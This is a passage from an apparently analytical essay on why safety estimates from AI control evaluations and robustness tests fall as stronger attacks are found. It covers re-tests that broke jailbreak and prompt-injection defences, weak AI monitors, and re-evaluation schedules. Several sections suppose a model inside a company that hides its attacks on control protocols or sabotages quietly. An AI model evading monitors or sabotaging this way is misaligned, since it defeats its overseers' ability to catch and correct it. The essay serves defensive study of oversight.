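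The same thing can happen in a control evaluation. Suppose loosening the monitor's threshold doubles the success rate of every attack, and the developer also requires a fivefold margin. If the accepted risk is 5%, the success rate must be at most 1% with the looser threshold, which corresponds to 0.5% with the normal one. If the model actually attacks in only one run in a hundred, the risk from known attacks is at most 0.005% per run, a thousandth of the risk the developer meant to accept.

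*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* makes a similar complaint about the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules for cleaning up polluted sites. It argues that the agency decided how much risk was acceptable, then told analysts to use methods that led to much stricter clean-up requirements than that level of risk called for.

Safety cases can also become too pessimistic when developers combine their confidence in separate claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calculates a lower bound on confidence in the main claim from confidence in the lower-level claims, and describes this bound as highly conservative. For example, if a conclusion requires ten claims to be true and each has a 95% probability, the probability that all ten are true could be as low as 50%, compared with about 60% if the claims are independent.

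The Safety Case Forum says the overall result should be conservative, but the individual inputs don't all have to be. It cites advice to use average values for nearly all inputs and cautious values for only one or two. It also recommends identifying every conservative assumption and testing how much each one affects the result. Another option is to calculate a range of possible risks instead of a single cautious figure. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) discusses doing this with simulations that draw the inputs at random from their distributions.

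These methods work best when analysts know roughly how uncertain each input is. In a control evaluation, nobody has a reliable distribution for the success rate of the best undiscovered attack. A developer could therefore underestimate the risk from unknown attacks even if its assumptions about known ones are far too pessimistic.

The Safety Case Forum prefers a larger, measurable margin over caution hidden in the assumptions. A red team could apply this by testing its best attacks at both the normal threshold and the looser one. If an attack succeeded in 3% of runs at the normal threshold and 6% at the looser one, the developer could report both figures and state separately how much margin it requires for attacks the team may have missed.

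## How fast have comparable estimates fallen in practice?

A safety margin should depend on how far similar estimates have fallen before, but no public long-run record of such declines seems to exist for control evaluations. To create one, a developer would have to keep a protocol unchanged, have red teams attack it again every few months, and publish each new estimate. Developers have good reasons not to do this, since they want to fix weaknesses as soon as they find them and the published results could help an attacker.

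Image classification has a public record of comparable estimates. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 defended classifiers. The leaderboard lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, and the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

Researchers have also retested published defences with a better search for attacks. If the defence, task and scoring stay the same, a large fall in the safety estimate shows how much the first test overestimated safety because its search missed stronger attacks.

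### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method was highly robust, even against an attacker who could inspect the whole classifier. The re-test fully defeated six defences and partly defeated a seventh. Under attack, four of these seven labelled no pictures correctly, two labelled 5% and 9% correctly, and one labelled 55%. The results came out in February 2018, about three months before the conference.

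The seven defences all made errors hard for the usual search to find but did not remove them. Their scores were high because the search had failed, which the original teams took for robustness. A defence by Madry and colleagues, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures, did not have this flaw. It kept an accuracy of 47%, and the re-test did not invalidate its claims.

Over the next two years, researchers got into the habit of designing attacks for the particular defence they were testing. Almost none of the defence papers had done this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless defeated all thirteen recent defences that they re-tested. Four of the results show how much the falls varied:

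| Defence | Published | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 2019 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 2019 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Mixup Inference's accuracy fell by only about 13 percentage points, but the same classifier scored 42.5% without the defence, so the defence added almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues also stopped the attack early because it took a lot of computation, and they expect further effort to lower the accuracy again.

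These falls did not require new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues say that the tools for a proper test were already well known, and that the original teams had applied them badly. All but one of those teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

The re-test of Ensemble Diversity shows how an estimate can fall during a single search. The original attack left accuracy at 48%. Better settings and more computation lowered it to 26%, then 20%, then 10%. Running the same attack for longer then made no difference. A search that stalls like this may only have exhausted one approach, although a red team might reasonably conclude that it had found everything. Repeating the attack from different starting points lowered accuracy to 7%. A different kind of attack lowered it to 5% and, after a few repetitions, to zero.

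### How large is a typical fall?

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of which were less than two years old. It therefore gives a better idea of how widely the falls in estimates vary than studies of a dozen defences, which can make every estimate look worthless. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack and ran it on every classifier without tailoring it to the defence. AutoAttack used about as much computation as the original tests did on average.

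Forty-nine of the classifiers always give the same answer for the same picture, and 48 of these scored lower in the re-test than their papers had reported. Thirteen fell by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. One fell from 64% to zero. Another nine results, from classifiers that behave partly at random, were all lower in the re-test, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Across the 46 classifiers in the paper's main table, the mean fall is about 10 points but the median is only about 4, because a few very large falls raise the mean. A 10-point margin would have covered the fall for 36 of the 49 classifiers, and a 30-point margin would have covered only five more.

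The classifiers with the highest reported accuracy often lost the most. The paper compares 25 classifiers on the same pictures, with the same limit on how much an attacker could change each picture. Of the five with the highest reported accuracy, four lost between 24 and 40 percentage points. The top-ranked classifier fell from 69% to 36%, which put it 17th. The classifier by Madry and colleagues rose from 17th to 10th, although its accuracy dropped from 47% to 44%.

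A high score can come from a weak search, so a list like this tends to put poorly tested classifiers near the top. A developer who tests several protocols and deploys the one with the highest safety estimate risks choosing a poorly tested one for the same reason, especially if a different red team tested each protocol.

Accuracy fell in the re-test for every classifier except one. That classifier's developers had reported 52.81% using a search that took far more computation than AutoAttack, and the re-test gave 52.84%. This single case suggests that an estimate from a thorough search can hold up when re-tested with a search that takes less computation.

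Estimates across the field may have fallen further than these figures suggest. Croce and Hein could not test every defence they wanted to, because several research teams did not reply or could not supply a model or code. The untested defences may have been weaker than the tested ones.

### Language models

Defences for language models have since also proved weaker than first reported. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) re-tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the re-test the rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

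One of these defenses, Meta SecAlign, came out in July 2025 with a reported attack success rate of 2%. Three months later, attacks in the re-test succeeded 96% of the time. In control evaluation terms, the safety estimate fell from 98% to 4%. A fivefold margin would have allowed for a success rate of 10%.

The 2% came from a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested two other defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, with both a fixed list and a search that adapted to each defence. Attacks from the fixed list succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while those found by the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95%. The defences were the same in both tests and no time had to pass between them, so the difference came entirely from the search.

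How much the attackers know about a defence can also change the result. An automated search against a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers did not know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A safety estimate based on the automated search alone would therefore still have fallen considerably once the participants' attacks were counted. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, since it compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with a single method.

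The re-test assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not measure how hard each defence was to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures this in hours of expert work, comparing two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to one system that worked on a wide range of requests about biological misuse. The other system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

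The two figures describe different systems, so they are evidence of progress by developers, not of how quickly the estimate for either system fell. They do show how long a claim that nobody can break the safeguards would have lasted once an expert started work. The UK AI Security Institute has found such jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. Developers therefore can't expect estimates to last longer just because models improve.

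More recently, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot. Comparing this with the seven-hour result can't show whether safeguards have weakened, because the earlier test concerned biology, not hacking. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, so the estimate expired. The institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem, which left no independent estimate to replace it.

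### When a different test gives a different answer

A search can also become stronger when the attacker can react to the model's replies. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products, published a comparison of 15 models from five companies, each tested with single prompts and with conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about 18% with single prompts and 73% with conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%.

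Attacks on three Amazon Nova models, by contrast, succeeded more often with single prompts than in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all the models in the conversation test, about 8%, but a relatively high rate with single prompts. Success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points between the two tests for more than half of the 15 models.

The Nova results are consistent with the rule that further searching can't raise a safety estimate, though they seem to contradict it. An attacker who is allowed a conversation could stop after one prompt, so a complete search of conversations should do at least as well as a search of single prompts on the same goals. The conversation test must therefore have missed attacks that the single prompts contained, or the two tests must have measured different things. If both tests fitted the threat model, a developer estimating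 a Nova model's safety would have to keep the worse result, because replacing the old test with the new one would have made the model look safer for no good reason.

Cisco's figures are weaker evidence about expiry than the re-tests, because they compare two methods rather than an earlier and a later estimate. Cisco also has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, but that doesn't make the figures wrong. A company trying to sell the idea that conversations are always more dangerous would not have invented the results for Amazon's models.

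### Estimates fall in steps

A developer can't use a standard half-life to work out how much of a 97% safety estimate to trust after six months, because estimates fall at very different rates, as two of the cases above show. Meta SecAlign's estimate fell from 98% to 4% in three months, which would be a half-life of about 20 days if the decay were steady. On the same assumption, the classifier by Madry and colleagues, which went from 47% to 44% between early 2018 and March 2020, would have a half-life of about 20 years.

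In both cases, the estimates stayed the same until somebody carried out a better search for attacks, and then dropped at once. The dates mostly reflect when researchers took an interest in a defence, and a weak defence that nobody attacks can keep a high score indefinitely. The quality of the first search is a better guide to how far an estimate may fall than the estimate's age.

In cryptography, by contrast, the accepted estimate of an algorithm's security can fall long before anyone can break it in practice. In 1995, NIST published SHA-1, an algorithm that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on such fingerprints, so they are unsafe if an attacker can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers expected this to take about 2⁸⁰ operations. In February 2005, three researchers announced an attack that needed only about 2⁶⁹, roughly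 2,000 times fewer, although SHA-1 had not changed.

In 2006, NIST told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures after 2010. In December 2022, it announced that SHA-1 should be out of use altogether by the end of 2030. Researchers first produced two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017, twelve years after the attack that prompted NIST's first warning.

SHA-1's users had this much time because even the improved attack required an enormous amount of computation. Attacks on the defences for classifiers and language models required far less. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point, that a defence isn't computationally secure in any real sense if an attacker can overcome it in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. Stronger attacks on a control protocol probably wouldn't require much computation either. When a red team finds one, it already works, so the developer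 may have no time to replace the protocol before the risk becomes real.

### Which parts of the comparison hold for control evaluations?

The estimates in these studies fell because the defence was fixed during the test and the attacker could adapt to it, and both are true of a control evaluation. Many control protocols also use an AI model as the monitor. Four of the twelve defences in the 2025 re-test were detectors that do a similar job for language models, and the most resistant of them let through 71% of attacks.

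However, the first estimate in a control evaluation should be better than most of the original estimates in the re-tests, because a red team that adapts its attacks from the start would not rely on a fixed list. This should make later falls smaller but can't prevent them, since nearly all of the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-test had already faced attacks that their developers considered adaptive.

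A protocol also usually combines several safeguards, whereas Nasr and colleagues mainly tested defences one at a time. They say their attacks still worked against several defences combined, so extra layers are not a reason to dismiss the comparison. But their attackers had unlimited attempts, and the automated search against the detectors received a confidence score after each one. A model inside a company would probably get less feedback and would risk discovery with each attempt. If the threat model includes these limits, a new attack may lower the estimate by less than the comparison suggests.

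Hundreds of people attacked the language-model defences, and the code for all thirteen defences in the 2020 re-test was public or available on request. Far fewer people look for attacks on companies' control protocols, because companies keep these protocols largely private. According to CNA, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research said in October 2026 that a three-week pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Each nonprofit had sent one researcher, and they said they had not verified the company's fixes.

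Published estimates for control protocols may fall less often than those for classifiers did, because so few people are searching for attacks. This would be poor evidence that the protocols are safer. Secrecy makes a protocol harder for outsiders to study, but the adversary in a control evaluation is the model, which works inside the company and may be able to read the company's code. A stronger model may also find attacks that no earlier red team could.

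Publication bias also makes the record look worse than it should, because researchers seldom publish attacks that failed. Some studies limited this effect by choosing their defences without regard to the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues say they reported every defence they had initially selected, and Athalye and colleagues covered nearly all the relevant papers from one conference. But these precautions can't correct for re-tests that nobody published because the defences held.

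The broad sample by Croce and Hein is therefore the best guide to how often large falls happen, but a developer can't use its median fall of four points as a safety margin for a control evaluation. The classifiers mostly started with accuracies far below the estimates a developer would want for a dangerous model. Four points would raise a classifier's error rate from 50% to 54%, but an attack success rate from 1% to 5%. The share of classifiers that suffered a large fall is more useful than the median. About a quarter did, usually with no sign of trouble in the original result, so a developer with several protocols should expect that some of their estimates may be badly wrong and be especially suspicious of the highest ones.

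## When should an evaluation be run again?

Developers can't tell from a safety estimate's age whether it still holds, so they need a policy for rechecking it. They can re-run the evaluation on fixed dates, re-run it after certain events, or keep a red team constantly searching for new attacks.

### Dates, events and continuous search

If evaluations are repeated on a fixed schedule, nobody has to notice a change for the next one to happen. For example, the red team might search for attacks every six months, even if the system is the same and no new attack has been publicized. Outsiders can also easily check whether the developer kept to the schedule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers plan regular reassessments, because safeguards that are robust enough at launch may not stay so as new jailbreaks develop.

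A fixed schedule can delay the search for new attacks. If evaluations run every six months and a stronger attack becomes possible at a random time, the red team starts looking for it three months later on average, and almost six months later at worst.

The developer also has to justify the length of the interval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. If a model stays below the company's alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level. The reviewers object that the company is meanwhile working to add some abilities that could undermine the argument, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, because they also make products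 more useful. They want developers to justify how long a safety case is valid and to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

One approach is to run an evaluation again after specific events. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing when a model overtakes the previous best, after major changes such as new tools or further training, and after outside developments such as the discovery of new ways to get around safeguards. Event triggers direct effort to where something has changed. They suit the two causes of expiry that evaluators can usually observe, a gain in capability and the publication of an attack.

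Triggers are much worse at catching the discovery of new attacks. An attack that nobody has found can't set off a trigger, so a developer that waits for one is relying on somebody else to search. This may be reasonable for jailbreaks, which many users try to find. It is a poor plan for a company's private control protocol if the only red team with access has moved on to other work. A developer that relies on triggers can also overlook a series of changes that are each too small to set one off.

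In the misuse safety case, Clymer and colleagues have the developer search continuously for new jailbreaks. Its red-teamers may spend months looking for them, follow what people post on the internet, and buy jailbreaks on the dark web with the resources that a novice would have. Alternatively, the developer could pay outsiders bounties for the jailbreaks they find. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous search to periodic testing because it is difficult to estimate how the risk develops between tests.

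Searching continuously for new attacks takes a lot of resources, and it may add little if the same people keep refining the same ideas. Coverage estimates can help show whether this is happening. Somebody also has to turn a stream of results into decisions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles to keeping a safety case always up to date, including too much incoming evidence and the difficulty of revising the argument automatically whenever a system's behaviour changes. If the next evaluation has a fixed date, someone at least has to decide then whether the deployment should continue.

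A developer can combine the three policies by searching continuously at a modest level, running a full evaluation after any major change, and setting a date by which it must run one anyway. To save money, it could borrow the AI Security Institute's tiered system. The institute starts with automated tests that take a few days, and moves on to manual work lasting up to several weeks if the results are concerning or surprising. But the institute leaves open how far a quick test can replace a thorough one. A quick test will probably consist mostly of attacks the team already has, so if the concern is an attack nobody has thought of, finding nothing is a weak reason to skip the thorough test.

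### Why repeating old attacks isn't enough

A regression test repeats known attacks, so it can't reveal an unknown one. In the earlier example, the estimate was 97% until the red team found a fourth attack. If the team had instead repeated its first three attacks every week for a year, the estimate would have stayed close to 97%, even though the fourth attack would have worked all year.

Those results would have provided no evidence about the fourth attack, because the three known attacks do equally well whether or not a stronger one exists (a likelihood ratio of 1).

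Regression tests are still useful for finding unintended changes. They can show that a later update has undone a repair, or that a supplier has altered a model the monitor relies on. Old attacks are better than new ones for this because the team knows what result to expect.

Regression results can mislead if the developer also uses the old attacks to improve its safeguards. The monitor may learn to recognise those attacks, so the results improve every quarter while the system stays just as vulnerable to others. To avoid fitting its safeguards to the red team's strategies, the developer in the misuse safety case doesn't train them on the team's requests, except when it patches a weakness.

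A developer should report the dates of both the last regression test and the last search for new attacks. "Last evaluated in September" could refer to either, but only the search can reveal a new attack that makes the safety estimate out of date.

### How likely is a new strongest attack?

A simple calculation gives a benchmark for how much a further search might change. Suppose a red team has tried *n* strategies and is about to try *m* more. Assume that the team thinks of strategies in random order of strength, so a strong one is no more likely to come early than late, and that no two are equally strong.

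The strongest of all *n* + *m* strategies is then equally likely to be in any position in the sequence. The team will find a new strongest strategy if that position is among the last *m*, and otherwise it won't. The probability is therefore

P(new strongest strategy in the next *m*) = *m* / (*n* + *m*)

After a red team has tried 40 attack strategies, the chance that the next 10 include one stronger than all 40 is 10/50, or 20%. For the next 40, the chance is 40/80, or 50%.

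The formula doesn't include time, because *m* doesn't grow in a month when nobody searches. The chance reaches 20% when the team has tried a quarter as many new strategies as it tried in the first search, which means 10 more after 40 or 100 more after 400. If new ideas come at a steady pace, the estimate from the longer search will take ten times as long to reach 20%.

The assumption of random order is the weak point. Weather records work in the same way. In a stable climate, the chance that this year is the hottest of the last 50 is one in 50, but in a warming climate it is higher. Better search tools have a similar effect because later strategies tend to be stronger than earlier ones. Suppose a new tool makes each new strategy as good, on average, as the best of *k* old ones. More exactly, suppose its strength has the same distribution as the best of *k* old strategies. Trying *m* new strategies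 is then like trying *km* old ones, and the chance becomes *km*/(*n* + *km*):

| Quality of new strategies | 10 more after 40 | 40 more after 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before (*k* = 1) | 20% | 50% |
| Best of two (*k* = 2) | 33% | 67% |
| Best of five (*k* = 5) | 56% | 83% |

In the re-tests of language-model defences, the number of attacks on the fixed list would not have helped predict what the adaptive search would find. A more capable model can have the same effect as a better tool.

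The benchmark is also too optimistic if the team counted variants as separate strategies. If its 40 strategies are versions of eight ideas, and the next ten are all new ideas, the chance is closer to 10/18, or 56%. But a good red team tries its most promising ideas first, so the formula overestimates the chance of later records.

A new strongest strategy may also be only slightly stronger than the old one. The 20% is the chance that the estimate falls at all, so a fall large enough to use up the safety margin is less likely.

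### How quickly must a developer notice?

How often a developer should search for new attacks also depends on how long it has before a new attack leads to harm. Clymer and colleagues work this out for their misuse case by simulating novices who start attempts to cause large-scale harm at various times. At a chosen moment in the simulation, someone finds a jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards. The researchers run the simulation many times and look at how the rate of successful attempts changes.

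The risk rises gradually to its new level, because an attempt takes a novice at least two weeks and may take months. Novices already at work make faster progress once the safeguards fail, and others start with an unprotected assistant. In the example Clymer and colleagues plot, the yearly risk passes the acceptable threshold three months after the jailbreak appears.

The developer undertakes to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem. It doesn't have to find a repair in that time, because it can restrict access to the assistant if nothing else works. That leaves two months for noticing:

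3 months until the risk passes the threshold − 1 month to respond = 2 months to notice

A footnote in the paper counts noticing as part of the month, in which case the two months are spare time. Either way, the general rule is

time to notice + time to respond < time to harm

The rule limits the interval between evaluations. If the red team searches at fixed intervals, noticing a new attack can take as long as the interval plus the search. If the threshold is three months away, a response takes a month and a search takes two weeks, the interval can be at most about six weeks.

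Even that assumes the red team finds the jailbreak in its first search after the jailbreak appears. Suppose the team runs a new search every two weeks, or about four in two months. If each search independently has a 50% chance of finding the jailbreak, the team has a 94% chance of finding it in time. If each search has a 10% chance, the team's overall chance is 34%.

The developer can gain time by acting on a forecast. The safety case requires the risk forecast for one month ahead to be below the threshold, so the developer may have to act while the current risk is still acceptable. Clymer and colleagues also suggest practising the response before launch, since withdrawing a model may take longer than planned if the developer has never done it.

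They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and call the one-month response time arbitrary. The calculation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the three months would then be too long.

### When one action does the damage

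The rule does not help if harm follows almost immediately. Clymer and colleagues say a month is too slow if a jailbreak would let a user cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question.

Control evaluations often concern threats of this kind. The model is already inside the company and may have the access it needs, so the time to harm could be the length of a single run. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives two examples of how quickly a single change can do damage, though neither involved a misbehaving AI. In August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

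With 45 minutes until the harm, no schedule of red-team searches would satisfy the rule. Even a continuous search helps only if the red team finds the attack before the model uses it. The developer therefore has to rely on measures that work without a warning, such as checking an action before it takes effect, limiting how much damage one action can do, and requiring a large safety margin before deployment. Limits on permissions can also make the rule usable again by slowing the harm. If a model can change only one of a company's hundred servers per day, it would take weeks to damage most of them, giving staff time to notice and respond.

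New attacks are also harder to notice in a control setting. People who find jailbreaks often share them, so a red team can learn about them from public posts. A model trying to cause harm would have a strong reason to keep its attack secret, and the first sign of it might be the damage. If the attack is sabotage that stays hidden for months, the developer may have time to prevent the harm, but only if somebody finds the sabotage.

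### Evidence with an expiry date

A developer with many estimates needs to track which ones are still current. Srivastava (2026) proposes a register for this in *R-BED*, a preprint dated November 2026. The preprint is about AI systems in general, but a control evaluation would fit the register's format.

Each entry in the register links a piece of evidence to the claim it supports. The entry records the exact configuration the evaluators tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and monitoring. It also gives the date of the test, the person responsible, the uncertainty, the events that would invalidate the evidence and the reassessment needed if one occurs. Every entry has a date by which someone must review it, and some have a later date on which the evidence expires. Permission to run the system can't outlast any evidence it depends on, so if one essential test expires on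 1 March and another on 1 June, the permission ends by 1 March.

When part of the system changes, the effect on the evidence depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relied on that part. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

| How much the evidence depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
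| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the evidence can support the existing permission until a deadline, but nobody may use it for new decisions until the evaluators have repeated the test. A developer that replaced its monitor with a very different one would lose its control estimate at once, while a small correction to a prompt might not affect the estimate.

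The advantage over a single expiry date is that the developer repeats only the tests that a change affects. But the table covers only changes to the system, so it doesn't cover a red team's discovery of a new attack. The developer would have to write its own trigger for this case, for example "any attack that succeeds in more than 5% of runs against any protocol with this monitor". Even then, the trigger depends on a new search, because attacks can't be recorded in the register until someone finds them.

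Srivastava acknowledges that adaptive adversaries can invalidate evidence, and that the proposal doesn't deal with many small patches adding up to a large change. The worked example is invented, and nobody has tested whether the register improves decisions. The suggested intervals, such as permission lasting at most 90 days for the systems that most need watching, are illustrations that each organisation would have to justify for itself. Consistent with the timing rule, the proposal also requires the developer to show that its monitoring detects a problem faster than the harm develops. A developer that doesn't know how long detection takes must assume it is too slow.

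Aviation regulators already enforce rules on when old evidence remains valid. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises three cases from DO-330, the standard for software tools that manufacturers use to get aircraft software certified. If the tool, its requirements and its environment have not changed since the manufacturer qualified the tool, it needs no requalification. If only the environment has changed, the manufacturer must show that the new one is equivalent and that the requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the manufacturer must requalify it, but an impact analysis can limit the work to the parts that the change affects.

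The rule for changed environments would suit control evaluations well because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A developer that wanted to reuse an estimate for a new group of users, or for a model with slightly different tools, would have to show that the difference didn't matter. Whether a change requires requalification depends on whether it affects what the tool's results prove about the aircraft software, not on how large the change is.

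A new attack can overturn the estimate from a control evaluation even if nothing on DO-330's list has changed, because the adversary chooses its actions. The rule for unchanged tools therefore doesn't carry over from ordinary software. An ordinary tool doesn't look for ways to make its own checks fail, so old evidence about an identical tool remains valid. The Common Criteria scheme for security products is a better guide for control evaluations, since its re-assessments test unchanged products against current attacks.

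### Does confidence decay smoothly?

Some researchers treat the loss of validity as gradual. In Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, the quantity that declines is the confidence that a decision, such as deploying a system, has enough evidence behind it. They illustrate the decline with a formula for exponential decay:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(−λ*t*)

Here *C*₀ is the initial confidence, *t* is the time since the evidence was new and λ is the decay rate. If τ is the lowest confidence that would justify the decision, the evidence expires at

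*t* = ln(*C*₀/τ) / λ

Suppose a developer starts with a confidence of 0.95 and needs at least 0.80. If confidence halves every year, the evidence expires after about three months. If it halves every three months, the evidence expires after about three weeks. With the starting and required confidence fixed, the formula gives an exact date for the next evaluation, but that date depends entirely on λ.

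*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) applies the same formula to AI agents that trade or spend money. An agent's robustness score decays after each audit, and the agent loses permission to handle larger sums when the score falls too low. The decay is exponential, so it is fastest at the start, although Baxi describes it as slow at first and then accelerating. For example, a score of 0.9 that halves every year loses about 0.26 in the first six months and 0.19 in the next six.

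Baxi adds audits at random times, and an audit becomes more likely the longer an agent has gone without one. If control evaluations were timed this way, the people who maintain the protocol couldn't prepare for a known date, for instance by giving human reviewers a lighter workload that week. Random audits don't help find unknown attacks unless they include a new search for them.

Neither paper reports a measured value of λ. Srivastava and Sah advise organisations to time new evaluations using an empirically estimated decay rate, which they would first have to obtain. They also say that the exponential is only illustrative and that real decay is frequently discontinuous. In the re-tests of published defences, the estimates did fall in sudden steps.

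There is also little research on how evidence about AI systems ages. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on validating AI agents, counts only 14 papers out of 262 that deal mainly with whether behaviour and evidence remain valid over time, compared with 105 on agents' behaviour. The survey doesn't judge the papers' quality, so these counts could understate the importance of a few good studies.

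Smooth decay better describes the chance that an estimate still holds than the estimate itself. An estimate of 97% stays at 97% until someone finds an attack strong enough to overturn it. If such attacks are found at a constant average rate λ, the chance that none has been found by time *t* is e^(−λ*t*).

Even on this reading, the exponential may have the wrong shape. It implies that an estimate is equally likely to fall in the next month whether it has survived a long search or a short one. In the benchmark with random order, the chance of surviving *m* more strategies is *n*/(*n* + *m*), so an estimate that has survived more strategies is more likely to survive the next ones. An estimate from 40 strategies has a 50% chance of surviving the next 40. If it does, it has a 67% chance of surviving the 40 after that, whereas under exponential decay the chance would still be 50%. But better tools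 and more capable models can make an old estimate more likely to fall, however many searches it has survived.

To measure the decay rate for control evaluations, researchers would need to search repeatedly for new attacks against unchanged protocols and record the effort spent each time. Until then, a developer has better reason to base its re-evaluation schedule on the time to harm than on an assumed half-life.

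### Which earlier estimates does a new attack affect?

When a red team finds a new attack on one protocol, the developer has to work out which of its other safety estimates may be wrong. Without good records, the developer would have to re-run every evaluation.

Evaluators faced a similar problem in the summer of 2026, when faults in test environments allowed AI models to reach real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a column in SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such cases. The evaluation company Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had disclosed all resulted from the same problem in one test scenario. Each customer therefore needed to know whether its tests had used the faulty configuration.

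The column recommends that every run leave a dated record of the test environment's version, its network access, its targets, and the configuration of the model and safeguards. Customers should be able to ask an evaluator to check past runs for a newly discovered fault. They should also be told about a fault in anything their tests used, even if it was found in somebody else's test. The columnist warns that these details are hard to reconstruct later, because logs may have expired and people may have changed a configuration without recording which tests used it.

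The same kind of record would help a developer decide which evaluations to rerun after a new attack. Suppose the developer has twelve control estimates, and the attack exploits a weakness in a particular monitor. The developer can see from the records that five of the protocols use that monitor, and that the red team already tried an equivalent attack on two of them without success. The developer can then start with the other three. If two of those have safety margins large enough to tolerate the attack succeeding as often as it did on the protocol where it was first found, the third is the most urgent to re-evaluate.

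To sort its estimates in this way, the developer needs to have recorded, for each one:

- the versions of the model, monitor and protocol rules;
- the attack strategies that the red team tried, with the number of runs and successes for each;
- the knowledge, access and time that the red team had;
- the decision that relied on the estimate, and the highest risk that the developer had agreed to accept;
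- the transcripts of the runs, so that evaluators can score them again if the scoring turns out to be faulty.

*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a register of privacy claims that includes the known blind spots of each test. For a control evaluation, these might include a type of task that the red team had no time to attack. If a new attack falls into a recorded blind spot, the developer knows immediately that the old estimate doesn't cover it. The paper also recommends keeping old versions of the register, so that a reviewer can check whether a claim held for as long as people relied on it.

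Records can only narrow the list of evaluations to rerun, because two protocols may share a weakness that nobody thought to record. Where it can, the developer should keep a working copy of each tested system so that it can run the new attack on the copy and measure the success rate directly.

The model may also have already used a newly discovered attack. Reviewers now know what to look for and may be able to find out from the logs of the model's actions. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, they can check only the last 30 days.

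## What do developers, auditors and laws require?

A developer that sets its own re-evaluation schedule can drop the schedule when it becomes inconvenient. Published commitments and laws make that harder. Their effect on a control evaluation depends on how often they require a review of the safety evidence, whether a new attack triggers an earlier review, who does the review, and what happens to the deployment in the meantime.

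Most triggers in these rules are changes to the system, such as a more capable model. A rule with such a trigger never applies to an unchanged system, however many attacks red teams find. A rule triggered by new knowledge would apply on the day a red team discovered a new attack, and a rule triggered by a fixed date would apply on that date even if the system had not changed.

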